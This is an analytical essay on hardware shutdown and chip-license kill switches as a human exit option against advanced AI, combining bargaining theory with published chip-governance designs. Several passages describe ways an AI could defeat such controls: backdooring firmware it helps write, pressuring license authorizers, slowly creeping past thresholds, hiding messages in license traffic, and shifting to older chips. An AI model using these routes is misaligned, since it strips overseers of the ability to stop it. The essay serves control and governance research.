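# Hardware Shutdown as a Human Exit Option Against Advanced AI

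## How a threat to withdraw computing power works in bargaining

Advanced AI systems run in data centers on large numbers of specialized processors called AI chips. These chips stop working without electricity, so people who control the chips or their power supply can, at least in principle, switch off the AI. Lawmakers and engineers mostly discuss this ability as a way to stop an AI in an emergency. Humans could also use it as protection during long-term, mutually beneficial cooperation with a very capable AI, in case the AI stops keeping to the terms.

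People and companies can protect themselves against each other in many ways, such as suing, dismissing an employee or calling the police. Few of these protections work against an AI system, which is not a legal person that a court can fine or jail, and which may be capable enough to evade any penalty its overseers devise. The overseers' remaining protection is control over compute, meaning the chips and processing the system needs to run.

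An exit option is one party's ability to end a relationship and live with what follows. Here it means that humans withdraw compute from an AI, which requires being able to cope without the AI as well as shut it down. A hospital that has handed its scheduling to an AI system can unplug it, but may then find that nobody remembers how to run the wards without it. A kill switch is any mechanism that lets someone stop a system quickly, whether in a chip, a building, a network or software. Humans can have a working kill switch without having a credible threat, which is a threat that the party making it would still want to carry out when the moment came.

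### Where people can stop an AI system

Refineries and chemical plants have safety instrumented systems, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in November 2026, starts from this precedent for emergency shutdown and sorts the AI equivalents by the level at which someone intervenes. The levels are hardware and physical infrastructure, communications networks, and software. At the physical level, an operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data center. On a network, an operator can temporarily block a single internet address or cut the connections between many. In software, the company that serves a model can restrict access to its API, the interface through which customers' programs reach the model, or block a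 harness, the surrounding program that lets a model use tools. Each level has "intervention owners", who hold technical control of the switch and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI.

Only the physical levels take compute away. Blocking an address or closing an API leaves the chips running and limits what the AI can reach, which may be enough when a human customer is misusing a commercial model. If an agent has escaped its test environment without the deployer's knowledge, Feldgoise and colleagues expect that people may need several broader switches at once and more coordination between their owners. Broader switches do more collateral damage. This is a problem for bargaining, because cutting off the AI whose breach people most want to deter may also do the most damage.

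*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips among the controls a data center could use. It is unclear whether such controls would work against a capable opponent. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them.

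### Threats that hurt the people who make them

People can use an off switch to stop an AI or to influence it. The economist Thomas Schelling described the general distinction between brute force and coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Brute force doesn't depend on what the other side wants, so it works against weeds and floods as well as armies. Coercion relies on the other side's wish to avoid harm, and it succeeds best when nobody has to inflict the harm. Unplugging a rogue system is brute force, while warning an AI that it will lose its chips after a breach is coercion. The warning can work only if the AI foresees the loss and wants to avoid it. Drivers make each other give way by threatening a collision, but Schelling observed that this threat is useless against an unmanned vehicle. Similarly, people could shut down an AI that was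 indifferent to losing its compute, but they couldn't deter it by threatening to do so.

Even if the AI minds being shut down, a shutdown hurts both sides, so people may have no reason to carry out the threat. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) treats this difficulty as central to bargaining. Someone who threatens to fight if attacked is only announcing what he would do anyway. Someone who threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour, or threatens to ram a car that will not yield, is announcing an act he would have no reason to perform, before or after the event. A threatened shutdown can be either kind, depending on the size of the breach. If the AI does enough damage, people will want to shut it down whatever they said beforehand, and by threatening they only inform it of this. If it does less, they would rather put up with it, and an AI that understands their position has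 reason to doubt them.

Game theorists have a formal test for such doubts called subgame perfection, a term from Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). A subgame is whatever remains of a game from a given point onward. In a game with two moves, the AI first keeps or breaches the bargain, and the humans then stay or leave. If the humans announce that they will leave after any breach, and the AI keeps the bargain, neither side can gain by changing its own plan alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. Yet leaving after a breach may be worse for the humans than staying, and this flaw in their plan does them no harm as long as no breach occurs.

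Reinhard Selten had introduced his requirement in 1965 to exclude plans of this sort. To satisfy it, a plan must be the best available choice in every subgame, including those that the players never reach. One checks this by working backward from the last move. If staying beats leaving once the breach has happened, the threat to leave fails the test, and an AI that reasons the same way will breach. (Selten's 1975 paper goes on to propose a stricter requirement, because subgame perfection does not remove every difficulty with the unreached parts of a game.)

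Schelling's remedy was for the threatener to commit in advance, changing the situation so that carrying out the threat becomes the best or only move. He can stake his reputation on it, hand the matter to an agent whose salary depends on carrying it out and who bears none of the resulting losses, or put the decision physically out of his own reach, as banks do with time locks on their vaults. A dead-man's switch uses the same idea. It stops a system unless someone keeps approving its operation, so nobody has to order the shutdown. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (2005) adds that the threatener can sink costs early, as in nuisance lawsuits. For compute, this would mean paying for backup staff and fallback systems before any dispute, so that less would be lost in a shutdown.

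A threat to withdraw computing power can work even if carrying it out would hurt the humans more than the AI. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* argue against the common belief that a threat must hurt its target more than the person making it. Schelling had already made the same point with the example of a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one, which may succeed if the other driver believes the threat. The effect of a shutdown threat therefore depends on whether the humans would carry it out.

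Committing to a threat through a contract with a third party, however, often just moves the negotiation to that party, because the opponent can buy a release from it. If one company or government office holds the keys that keep AI chips running, an AI, or the customers who depend on it, would apply pressure there. Commitments are also hard to keep after a breach, because the threat has already failed in its purpose and both sides now share an interest in finding a reason not to carry it out. A vague trigger such as "serious misconduct" gives them one. Schelling therefore advised tying threats to visible acts and leaving as little as possible to judgment, even if the line has to be somewhat arbitrary.

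A sharp line is vulnerable to an opponent who stays just below it. In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the 1966 book, Schelling described a child forbidden to go into the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and before long his parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight. An AI that took slightly more computing time or authority each month would present its overseers with the same problem, since no single month's increase would justify a shutdown.

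Schelling's "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956) goes part of the way toward explaining how to make such a threat believable, using foreign aid as an example. Ending aid altogether would be so painful to both governments that the recipient doesn't take the threat seriously. A small cut for each small misuse of funds is believable, and after a few cuts the recipient learns that the donor will follow through. Landlords, similarly, find it easier to shut off a tenant's utilities than to evict him by force. People could likewise reduce an AI's allotment of chips by a few percent for each infraction. The method works only if both the offense and the penalty come in small units. Processing time can be divided this way, but a single catastrophic act of sabotage can't. Schelling used the term "compellence" for threats meant to make an opponent act rather than to deter him, and held that whoever applies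 the pressure must be able to tolerate it for as long as it takes to work. If a cut in computing power is to last until the AI changes its conduct, people must be able to bear it for that long.

### What the right to leave is worth in a negotiation

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of leaving as a sanction. When a firm or an organization deteriorates, its customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when the people complaining could leave, although people who can leave easily also have less reason to complain. Hirschman placed the boycott between exit and voice, since boycotters leave but promise to return once the other side changes its behavior. A temporary withdrawal of compute resembles a boycott, and a permanent one is exit.

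Bargaining theory suggests that the right to leave helps a party less than one might hope. Economists used to apply the Nash bargaining solution by giving each party its outside option, meaning what it could get elsewhere, plus half of whatever the agreement added. On that view, any improvement in a party's outside option improves its deal. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, predicted instead that an outside option doesn't affect the deal unless the bargainer would actually take it.

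Suppose two parties have 10 units to share and would ordinarily take 5 each, but one of them then acquires an alternative worth 3. Under the older method, that party gets 3 plus half of the remaining 7, which makes 6.5. Under the outside-option principle, it still gets 5, because it would not give up 5 to take 3, and the other side knows this. If the alternative is worth 7, that party would do better by leaving, so the other side has to offer 7 and keep 3. The experiment used students at the London School of Economics who had no training in bargaining theory, and its results fitted the outside-option principle better than the older method.

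The option to exit therefore guarantees humans a minimum share but does not raise their share above that minimum. If they would be much worse off without the AI than with it on middling terms, being free to leave will not improve those terms.

Theorists have since found exceptions to the outside-option principle. Watson (2020), in *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, studied bargaining in which only one side can end the talks, which is roughly the human position if the AI has nowhere else to run. He showed that the principle can fail when exit would leave the two sides almost as well off, combined, as an agreement would. The side with the option may then get less than it would have without it. But in his model this requires an exit that leaves the other side well off, and a shutdown presumably leaves the AI with little or nothing. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations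 for the Outside Option Principle*, considered a seller who can trade with either of two buyers and found a wide range of possible prices, some of them far from the price the principle implies. Their case is closer to humans choosing between two rival AI systems than to humans deciding whether to keep a single AI running.

It also matters whether people can reverse the threatened step. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, calls an alternative an outside option if a party must end the bargaining to enjoy it, and an inside option if the party can enjoy it while talks continue. Someone selling a house can live in it while haggling, but can collect a rival buyer's money only by breaking off with the first buyer. In one of his examples, restoring a farmer's topsoil would cost a miner $30,000 and is worth $8,000 to the farmer. By the older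 method, the farmer could demand $19,000 for waiving the work. Wickelgren argues that the farmer will get only $8,000, because the restoration, once done, leaves nothing to bargain over, and the farmer has no reason to insist on it if the miner offers him its full value. By contrast, a seller with a right to continue monthly coal deliveries can keep earning while the parties negotiate, which gives the seller real leverage.

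Pausing an AI's compute is reversible, unlike destroying its chips or deleting its last copy. A pause should shift the terms toward whichever side can bear it better, which will not always be the human side.

### A model of when leaving pays

None of these works deals with compute, so the following model is an original illustration. Its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

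In each period humans gain b from the AI and lose d to its breach. The discount factor D says how much the next period counts beside the present one, so that at D = 0.9 a unit next period is worth 0.9 units now. Life without the AI is worth 0 per period. Leaving has a disruption cost c, a one-time loss that humans suffer when they withdraw the AI's services. Humans who stay receive b − d in every period from now on, and that stream is worth (b − d)/(1 − D) today. Humans who leave receive −c. Leaving is therefore better when

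(d − b)/(1 − D) > c,

and the largest harm per period that humans will tolerate is

b + (1 − D)c.

With b = 10, D = 0.9 and c = 15, the humans tolerate harm up to 11.5 per period. If the disruption cost is 40 instead, they tolerate harm up to 14. At 11.5 they lose 1.5 per period, and the present value of that loss is 15, the same as the cost of leaving. They would have been better off never adopting the AI, but they still keep it. Even if leaving were free, they would tolerate harm up to 10, because up to that point the AI's benefits cover the harm. As in the bargaining literature, the option to leave sets a floor on the humans' payoff, but here the disruption cost lowers that floor.

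Now suppose that the switch works only with probability p. The humans pay c whether or not it works, because they have to interrupt services in order to try. If it fails, the breach continues for good and they suffer a further loss r, for instance through retaliation. An attempt is then worth −c + (1 − p)[(b − d)/(1 − D) − r]. Setting this against the value of staying gives the same condition as before, with c replaced by

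[c + (1 − p)r]/p.

| Situation (b = 10, D = 0.9) | c | p | r | Effective cost of leaving | Harm tolerated per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable switch, cheap disruption | 15 | 1 | – | 15 | 11.5 |
| Reliable switch, costly disruption | 40 | 1 | – | 40 | 14 |
| Switch works half the time, failure harmless | 15 | 0.5 | 0 | 30 | 13 |
| Switch works half the time, failure costs 10 | 15 | 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 14 |
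| Switch works a quarter of the time, failure costs 10 | 15 | 0.25 | 10 | 90 | 19 |

A switch that works half the time, with small losses from disruption, gives the same result (14) as a perfect switch with large losses. An AI deciding how much it could get away with would have no reason to treat the two differently. Engineers strengthen the threat when they make the switch more reliable, as do managers when they keep a fallback in working order.

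Impatience weakens the threat. When the loss from a shutdown is c = 15, lowering the discount factor to D = 0.5 raises the harm humans will tolerate from 11.5 to 17.5. An official who would be held responsible for a blackout this month but will have left office by next year may well discount the future that steeply. Growing dependence on the AI, which researchers can measure, has a similar effect. If it raises c from 15 to 40 over some years, the AI can increase its take from 11 to 13.5 over the same period without ever giving humans enough reason to withdraw its computing power.

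The model idealizes the humans by treating them as a single decision-maker who sees the harm exactly. Real people would disagree about the size of the harm and would often notice it late.

### Why the AI needs an assurance as well

The threat "One more step and I shoot" deters only someone who believes he won't be shot if he stops. Schelling pointed out that every coercive threat needs a matching assurance, because a threat is meant to give the other side a choice. Suppose an AI expects a shutdown with probability 0.6 if it breaches the bargain and 0.5 if it keeps it. Only the difference of 0.1 gives it a reason to keep the bargain. Humans could strengthen the threat by making shutdown more certain after a breach or, just as effectively, by making it less likely when the AI complies. If the two probabilities are equal, the threat gives the AI no reason to comply, however reliable the switch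 is. In his discussion of surprise attack, Schelling added that an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to do what one hoped to deter, and to do it sooner. The same danger applies to off switches.

Operators would find it hard to assure an AI that good conduct will keep it running. Schelling observed that the legal right to be sued benefits corporations because it lets them make binding promises, without which nobody would lend to them or sign contracts with them. An AI cannot sue its operators for switching it off without cause, so they cannot bind themselves to it in this way. A company that retired each model as soon as a better one was ready would also give its models little reason to believe such an assurance.

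The assurance becomes more credible the longer the AI keeps the bargain and the humans leave it on. Two parties who distrust each other can also divide a large exchange into small ones. In Schelling's example, two donors will each give a million dollars to the Red Cross only if the other does. Neither wants to give the whole sum first, but if they alternate in small installments, neither ever risks more than one installment. Humans and an AI could extend trust to each other in the same way, provided that the AI could not gain more from one large betrayal at the end than from all the installments before it.

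A precise trigger strengthens both the threat and the assurance, because the AI can see what would cause a shutdown and what would not. A dead-man's switch strengthens the threat, since nobody has to act to carry it out, but weakens the assurance, since a missed renewal or a clerical error would shut down an AI that had kept the bargain.

### Five tests for a shutdown mechanism

These considerations yield five questions to put to any mechanism for withdrawing compute, whatever level it works at.

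1. Does it work? The mechanism has to stop the AI even if someone has tampered with the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that starts a device and controls its basic functions) or its surroundings. In the model this is the probability p.

2. Can an AI, or someone acting for it, corrupt it beforehand? Chips pass through many hands and much design software before they reach a data center. A secretly corrupted switch is worse than a visibly broken one: humans would go on relying on it, and the AI would know that p was zero.

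3. Whom does it reach? A mechanism may miss copies of the AI that run on other chips, and it may cut off hospitals or businesses that share the same building. Copies that survive lower p, and bystanders who lose service raise c.

4. How fast is it? An AI chip whose license runs for another month can do another month of harm. Orders take time as well. Feldgoise and colleagues note that whoever issues one must first work out where the incident originates, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them.

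5. Would people use it? The answer depends on the disruption cost, on how much the people deciding care about later years, and on whether the person who holds the key is also the one who would take the blame for the damage.

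## Chips that stop without a fresh license

Engineers could build a dead-man's switch into the AI chip. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid license, which is a short, digitally signed message that permits a limited amount of use. The authorizer (the person, company, government or group that holds the signing keys) issues a new license before the old one runs out, and can disable the chip by no longer issuing them. The chip does not need a permanent network connection, because its owner can get a license by any route and load it.

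A stop command sent over a network would be simpler than an expiring license, but it might never arrive because the chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block the command. A smuggled chip may also be in an unknown building with no internet connection. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) therefore regard expiring licenses as the only reliable remote off switch. An AI that managed its own data center's network could also block a stop command, but it could not produce a license without the authorizer's key.

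Early proposals dealt mainly with export controls and aimed to make smuggled chips useless. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would keep the chip from running unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current license from the manufacturer or a regulator. Related on-chip mechanisms are already widely used. iPhones use them to keep out unauthorized apps, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. But manufacturers did not design these commercial versions to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to close that gap.

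The RAND Corporation, a research institute, described a similar scheme in the same month. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a chip under this scheme would drop to 1% of its performance when its license expired, and RAND compared this with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that locks some processor features behind a license. At 1%, ten thousand chips do the work of a hundred, so the drop would nearly stop a large AI system.

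### A license check in firmware

James Petrie has published two detailed designs. The first, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), is the simplest he could devise for chips that customers already own, and it needs only a firmware update. Each license is a small file that identifies one chip, carries its own serial number and permits a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks by which a processor times its work. Petrie's example permits 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week.

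When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a stored license. It checks that the license names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any the chip has used before, and that the regulator's signature is genuine. The regulator signs with a private key, and the firmware contains the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot create one. If the license passes, the firmware records its serial number, adds the permitted cycles to a meter and lets the chip run. The meter counts down as the chip works, and at zero the chip halts until it finds another valid license.

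The design depends on three security features. Firmware verification lets the chip start only with firmware the manufacturer has signed, so an owner cannot load a version that skips the license check. Rollback protection prevents the owner from reinstalling an older signed version that predates the check. Secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and resists tampering, holds the chip's identity and the record of used licenses. Nvidia's product brief for its H100 chip mentions the first two features. Petrie inferred that the H100 also has the third, because rollback protection must store a version number securely, but he could not tell how much of that memory was free. If there is too little, the chip could instead send the regulator a new request containing random data each time it starts.

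Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, with deployment possible within a year in the best case. The design that allows this speed protects the entire chip with only one firmware check, one meter and one halting step, so an attacker with physical access who defeats any of them can use the whole chip. Petrie expected such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

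Flaws in the firmware would spread much more easily. If the manufacturer signs a faulty release, owners who haven't installed a newer one can exploit the fault indefinitely. Someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could make firmware that needs no license, and an employee could do the same by slipping a backdoor into a genuine release. For an AI that helped write or review the manufacturer's code, adding a backdoor might be easier than any laboratory attack.

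### Thousands of locks on one chip

The second design would go into new chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each of which enforces the license independently:

1. When the chip receives power, the usage allowance in every block is zero.
2. Each block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the chip sends it to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
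3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license for that nonce with its private key and sends the license back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation that the block permits uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the piece of essential logic it controls.

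The essential logic can be very simple, such as an adder or a switch that sends data left or right, as long as the chip cannot compute correctly without it. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie wanted to reverse the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

The blocks take up little space. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, or a little under 40,000 transistors per block at four transistors per gate. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

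The nonce also makes licenses hard to stockpile. In the firmware design, an owner could collect spare licenses and keep the chip running after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposed requiring proof that the chip had used its old licenses before granting more. In the block design, each license is valid for only one random number. An owner could still build up a large allowance by requesting licenses often, since each one adds to the total. The authorizer would therefore have to limit how much it signs for.

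Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on the same chip, so that one mathematical breakthrough or hidden flaw could not unlock all of them. In one kind, which uses no cryptography, the factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authorizer a copy. Each license has to supply 50 of these bits, chosen at random. After about a hundred licenses over five years, half of the secret bits would be known, so an attacker forging the next license would have to guess about 25 bits, which allows about 33 million combinations. If the block accepts one guess per second, trying them all would take about a year.

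### From paper to prototype

Petrie's block design exists only on paper. In April 2026 Ansari classed hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", his category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. Even a finished design would spread slowly. Petrie noted that hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips take longer still to displace old ones. Ansari cites an estimate from the CNAS proposal that wide deployment would take about four years after development finished. Until then, an AI could avoid the license requirement by moving to older chips.

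Two related devices have gone further. The first belongs to a broader proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This guarantee processor would check the chip's work against rules, which could include a license requirement, and could block that work. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) reports work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, which was not intended to meet the proposal's full security requirements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still describes FlexHEG modules as conceptual and recommends developing offline licensing in parallel.

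The second device works, but it has a different purpose. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a gate between an ordinary processor and an accelerator, the part that does the heavy arithmetic for a language model. The gate runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. A separate board approves each job by encrypting its complete instructions together with a sequence number. The gate holds each job until it has verified all of the instructions, accepts only a sequence number newer than the last, and then starts the accelerator itself. In a test on a device running a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs, blocked all 14,700 that had been altered or resent, and delayed the start of each job by about ten microseconds.

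El-Hadedy's accelerator can run nothing without approval, so an authority could stop it by no longer approving jobs, although he did not design it as an off switch. His assumptions about the attacker also fit a misbehaving AI. He assumes that the software operating the accelerator is authorized but may be faulty or hostile, and he cites a recent incident in which an AI agent gained access to production machine-learning systems. However, he excludes physical attacks, and anyone able to reset or reconfigure the chip could load a different key. His test device was a small embedded system, far from the scale of a data center.

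### Tampering with finished chips

An attacker who has a finished chip can try to feed it an old license, route the work around the locks, disturb the chip electrically so that a check gives the wrong answer, or physically edit the circuits. Petrie's block design has a defense against each. The nonces make old licenses worthless, and auditors would check the layout to confirm that every path through the chip passes several blocks. Disturbing thousands of separate circuits at once is much harder than disturbing one, especially if they run their checks at random times. The smallest features on modern AI chips are finer than most circuit-editing tools can resolve, and the security transistors would sit right beside the logic they control, so a slip would ruin the chip. (Inspectors would also take apart sample chips to look for changes made during design or manufacture.)

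A FlexHEG device relies on its enclosure instead. If sensors detect an attempt to open it, the device wipes its secret keys and can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell enclosures with the highest American security certification, but these protect small cryptographic processors, and AI chips give off far more heat. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues concluded from the public literature that the best enclosures are very hard to defeat, but they did not know whether a state could do it or what it would cost per chip. According to Ansari, a single guarantee processor is easier to armor than thousands of blocks exposed across the chip, but it is again a single point of failure, without the redundancy the blocks provide.

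Governments may not need chips that fully resist tampering. CNAS recommended making chips tamper-evident first, so that interference leaves permanent marks, and Ansari argues that this is the right standard, as with inspections of nuclear material. Tamper evidence works if inspectors visit and the harm can wait until they do. The harm from a misbehaving AI probably can't wait, and its shutdown switch could be disabled after one inspection without anyone finding out until the next.

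All of these defenses assume an attacker who wants to run chips without permission. Petrie mainly considers a covert project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise that is trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more. His more ambitious case is a state that openly attacks chips it possesses. He leaves how the authorizer decides outside the paper's scope. But an AI that people rely on already runs on licensed chips. As long as the authorizer keeps signing, the AI has no need to tamper with anything, so it would do better to influence the people who issue the licenses, their advisers, or the customers who would complain if the service stopped.

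### How long a license should last

A chip stops whether the authorizer refuses to renew its license or the renewal message fails to get through. The length of the license therefore determines both how long an AI can keep running after a refusal and how long lawful users can keep running their chips without contact. With a 7-day license, an AI can run for up to 7 days after its last renewal. A 12-hour license cuts this to 12 hours, but a 12-hour communications failure then stops every lawful user as well.

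Renewing a license early protects users from outages, but it weakens the exit by the same amount because an AI can keep running on the time that remains. Suppose the owner renews a 7-day license every day, and each renewal restores the full 7 days. At least 6 days always remain, so lawful users can get through any outage of up to 6 days. If the authorizer refuses to renew, an AI can also keep running for 6 to 7 days. In general, if a license lasts L and the owner renews it every R, users can get through any outage of up to L − R, and an AI can keep running for between L − R and L after a refusal.

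| License length | Renewed every | Outage that users always survive | AI runs on after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 to 12 hours |
| 2 days | 12 hours | 36 hours | 36 to 48 hours |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 days | 6 to 7 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 days | 60 to 90 days |

The FlexHEG reports would require firmware updates at roughly the interval in the last row, for example every three months. That may be often enough to keep the rules current, but it is far too slow to stop an AI in the middle of a breach.

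Petrie suggests licenses lasting days, with backup channels such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices. These channels are the best way to ease the trade-off, because if they guarantee that no outage lasts more than a few hours, the authorizer can shorten the license without stopping lawful users' chips. But they also add traffic to data centers that operators have deliberately isolated. Collecting the nonces requires about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, and Petrie acknowledges that these operators may worry about leaks. An AI held in such a data center might try to hide messages in that data.

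The allowance in each block also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a regional blackout, operators would therefore need a working link to the authorizer before they could restart any AI chip, however long their licenses were.

Both of Petrie's designs measure use instead of time. A "7-day" license means seven days of work at full speed, and an owner who runs the chip at half speed can stretch it to two weeks. A fixed expiry date would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that nobody can turn back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists accurate timekeeping among the requirements for a FlexHEG device.

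### One signature or several

Anyone who steals the authorizer's private key can issue unlimited licenses, and destroying every copy of the key disables the chips for good. Keeping backups in several places protects against destruction but gives thieves more places to steal the key from. Petrie's precautions include hardened storage, a different key for each batch of chips, and a quorum, which requires several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys. He also argued in the 2024 paper that chip makers should not decide on licenses, because they would want to avoid the bad publicity from denying them. Chip makers could still deliver licenses that a regulator had approved.

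When a chip's license can come from several authorizers, the rule for combining their signatures matters more than their number. Petrie and colleagues note that a chip could require a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority, or from all of them. If any one signature is enough, the chip stops only when every government refuses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) recommends this any-one rule as a protection against abuse, since no single state could then disable another's chips. If all must sign, any one government can stop the chip by doing nothing. More generally, when k of n authorizers must sign for a chip to continue, n − k + 1 refusals will stop it.

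The model from the previous section shows how much this matters. Suppose five authorizers each gain 10 per period from the AI and discount the future at D = 0.9, but would lose 5, 10, 15, 25 and 40 respectively from a shutdown. Each refuses to sign once it would be better off leaving than staying. The last column assumes each authorizer has an independent 2% chance of accidentally missing a renewal. As before, the numbers are only illustrative.

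| Signatures needed, of 5 | Refusals that stop the chips | Harm tolerated per period | Chance of an accidental stop at each renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 14 | Almost 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 0.008% |
| 5 | 1 | 10.5 | 9.6% |

If any one of the five authorizers can renew the license, the one most dependent on the AI can keep the chips running even when the other four want to stop. If all five must sign, the least dependent one can stop the chips by refusing. The exit is therefore easier to take when many people must approve continuing than when many must approve stopping.

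If each of the five authorizers gives in to pressure half the time, independently of the others, an AI obtains its renewal 97% of the time when any one of them can grant it and 3% of the time when all five must agree. In practice, their decisions would hardly be independent. A shutdown that threatened hospitals and payment systems in all five countries would push all five governments toward signing at once, which would shrink the advantage of requiring unanimity.

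Unanimity also makes it less certain that a well-behaved AI will keep running. With daily renewals and no time to retry, the five authorizers in the table would accidentally switch it off about once every ten days. Retries and longer licenses would reduce these accidents but also delay a deliberate stop. The majority rule does well on both counts in this example, because three authorizers would rarely be absent by accident at the same time.

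Aarne and Petrie consider a system in which major states must all sign each update to the chips' rules, and every device locks if they fail to agree before the current version expires. One state could then use its veto to demand concessions. Worse, a state that had secretly unlocked its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. An AI that had freed some chips from the license check could likewise benefit when the remaining chips shut down.

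They propose letting fewer signatories, possibly only one, extend the life of the current version. This prevents a deadlock from stopping the world's chips, but it also brings back the any-one rule, since a single friendly government could keep an AI running while the others tried to withdraw. They suggest requiring a majority for extensions, though two of three signatories could still coerce the third. They also consider accepting the veto, reasoning that AI development should perhaps proceed only with the consent of every major power.

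Nobody has tried any of this. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of AI training as speculative, with no prototype and no settled plan for when a signatory fails to respond. He thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept a switch that gave another government power over their chips.

### Whether stopping by default makes the exit credible

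A dead-man's switch makes shutdown the default, but it doesn't change whether the authorizer prefers a shutdown. Renewing a license takes almost no effort, while refusing causes the full disruption of a shutdown. An authorizer whose loss from a shutdown was 15 in the earlier model would tolerate harm of 11.5 per period, whether it had to order the shutdown or only withhold a signature. Unlike bank staff, who cannot open a time-locked vault early, an authorizer under pressure can always sign.

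Stopping by default does help if the authorizer cannot act. An AI gains nothing by cutting communications, disabling the officials in charge or starting a dispute that keeps them from deciding, because the chips stop in each case. It also has to obtain approval repeatedly. A group of authorizers that needed a majority to order a shutdown might argue for months, but if they needed a majority to renew the licenses, the licenses would lapse during the same argument.

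Automation could remove even this advantage. In calculating how often a nonce might repeat, Petrie assumed a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licenses per block per day. This comes to 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Software would have to produce them, and it would continue until somebody stopped it. The chips would still stop without new licenses, but someone would have to act to cut the licenses off. Making shutdown the default again would require signing software that stops unless named officials renew its authority, perhaps every day. Those officials would then be making a single visible decision, and everyone affected could lobby them about it.

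Authorizers would refuse more readily if refusing caused less disruption. The FlexHEG reports suggest a "baseline ruleset", under which a chip without a license could still do some work, such as small jobs on isolated clusters or tasks that authorities had approved as safe. If this kept essential services running and reduced the disruption from 40 to 15, then in the model the harm people would tolerate would fall from 14 to 11.5. But the approvals would be permanent, and Petrie and colleagues warn that a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release. If officials had approved the AI that later broke its bargain, refusing a license would no longer stop it.

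An authorizer could also give up the ability to renew licenses by destroying its signing keys. Petrie treats the destruction of all the keys as an attack, but authorizers could do it deliberately after a serious breach. Once the last licenses ran out, nobody could pressure them into turning the chips back on. If each batch of chips had its own key, they could destroy one key at a time, much as Schelling's aid donor makes a small cut for each small misuse of funds. Authorizers might hesitate because each step would permanently disable expensive hardware, and the AI could not regain those chips by behaving better. The AI would also have to believe that no copy of the key survived, and the backups that protect the keys against sabotage would give it a reason to doubt that.

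## Slowing chips instead of stopping them

When a license expires, the chips in Petrie's designs stop and those in RAND's almost stop. A milder option is throttling, which means deliberately slowing a chip without stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), by Ma and Forzani with their Princeton colleagues Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff, proposes four controls for doing this and tests them on a simulated Nvidia A100, the data center chip that preceded the H100.

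### Which controls slow which work

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill it reads the whole prompt at once, and during decode it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), prefill speed often depends on how fast the chip calculates, and decode speed on how fast data arrive from memory.

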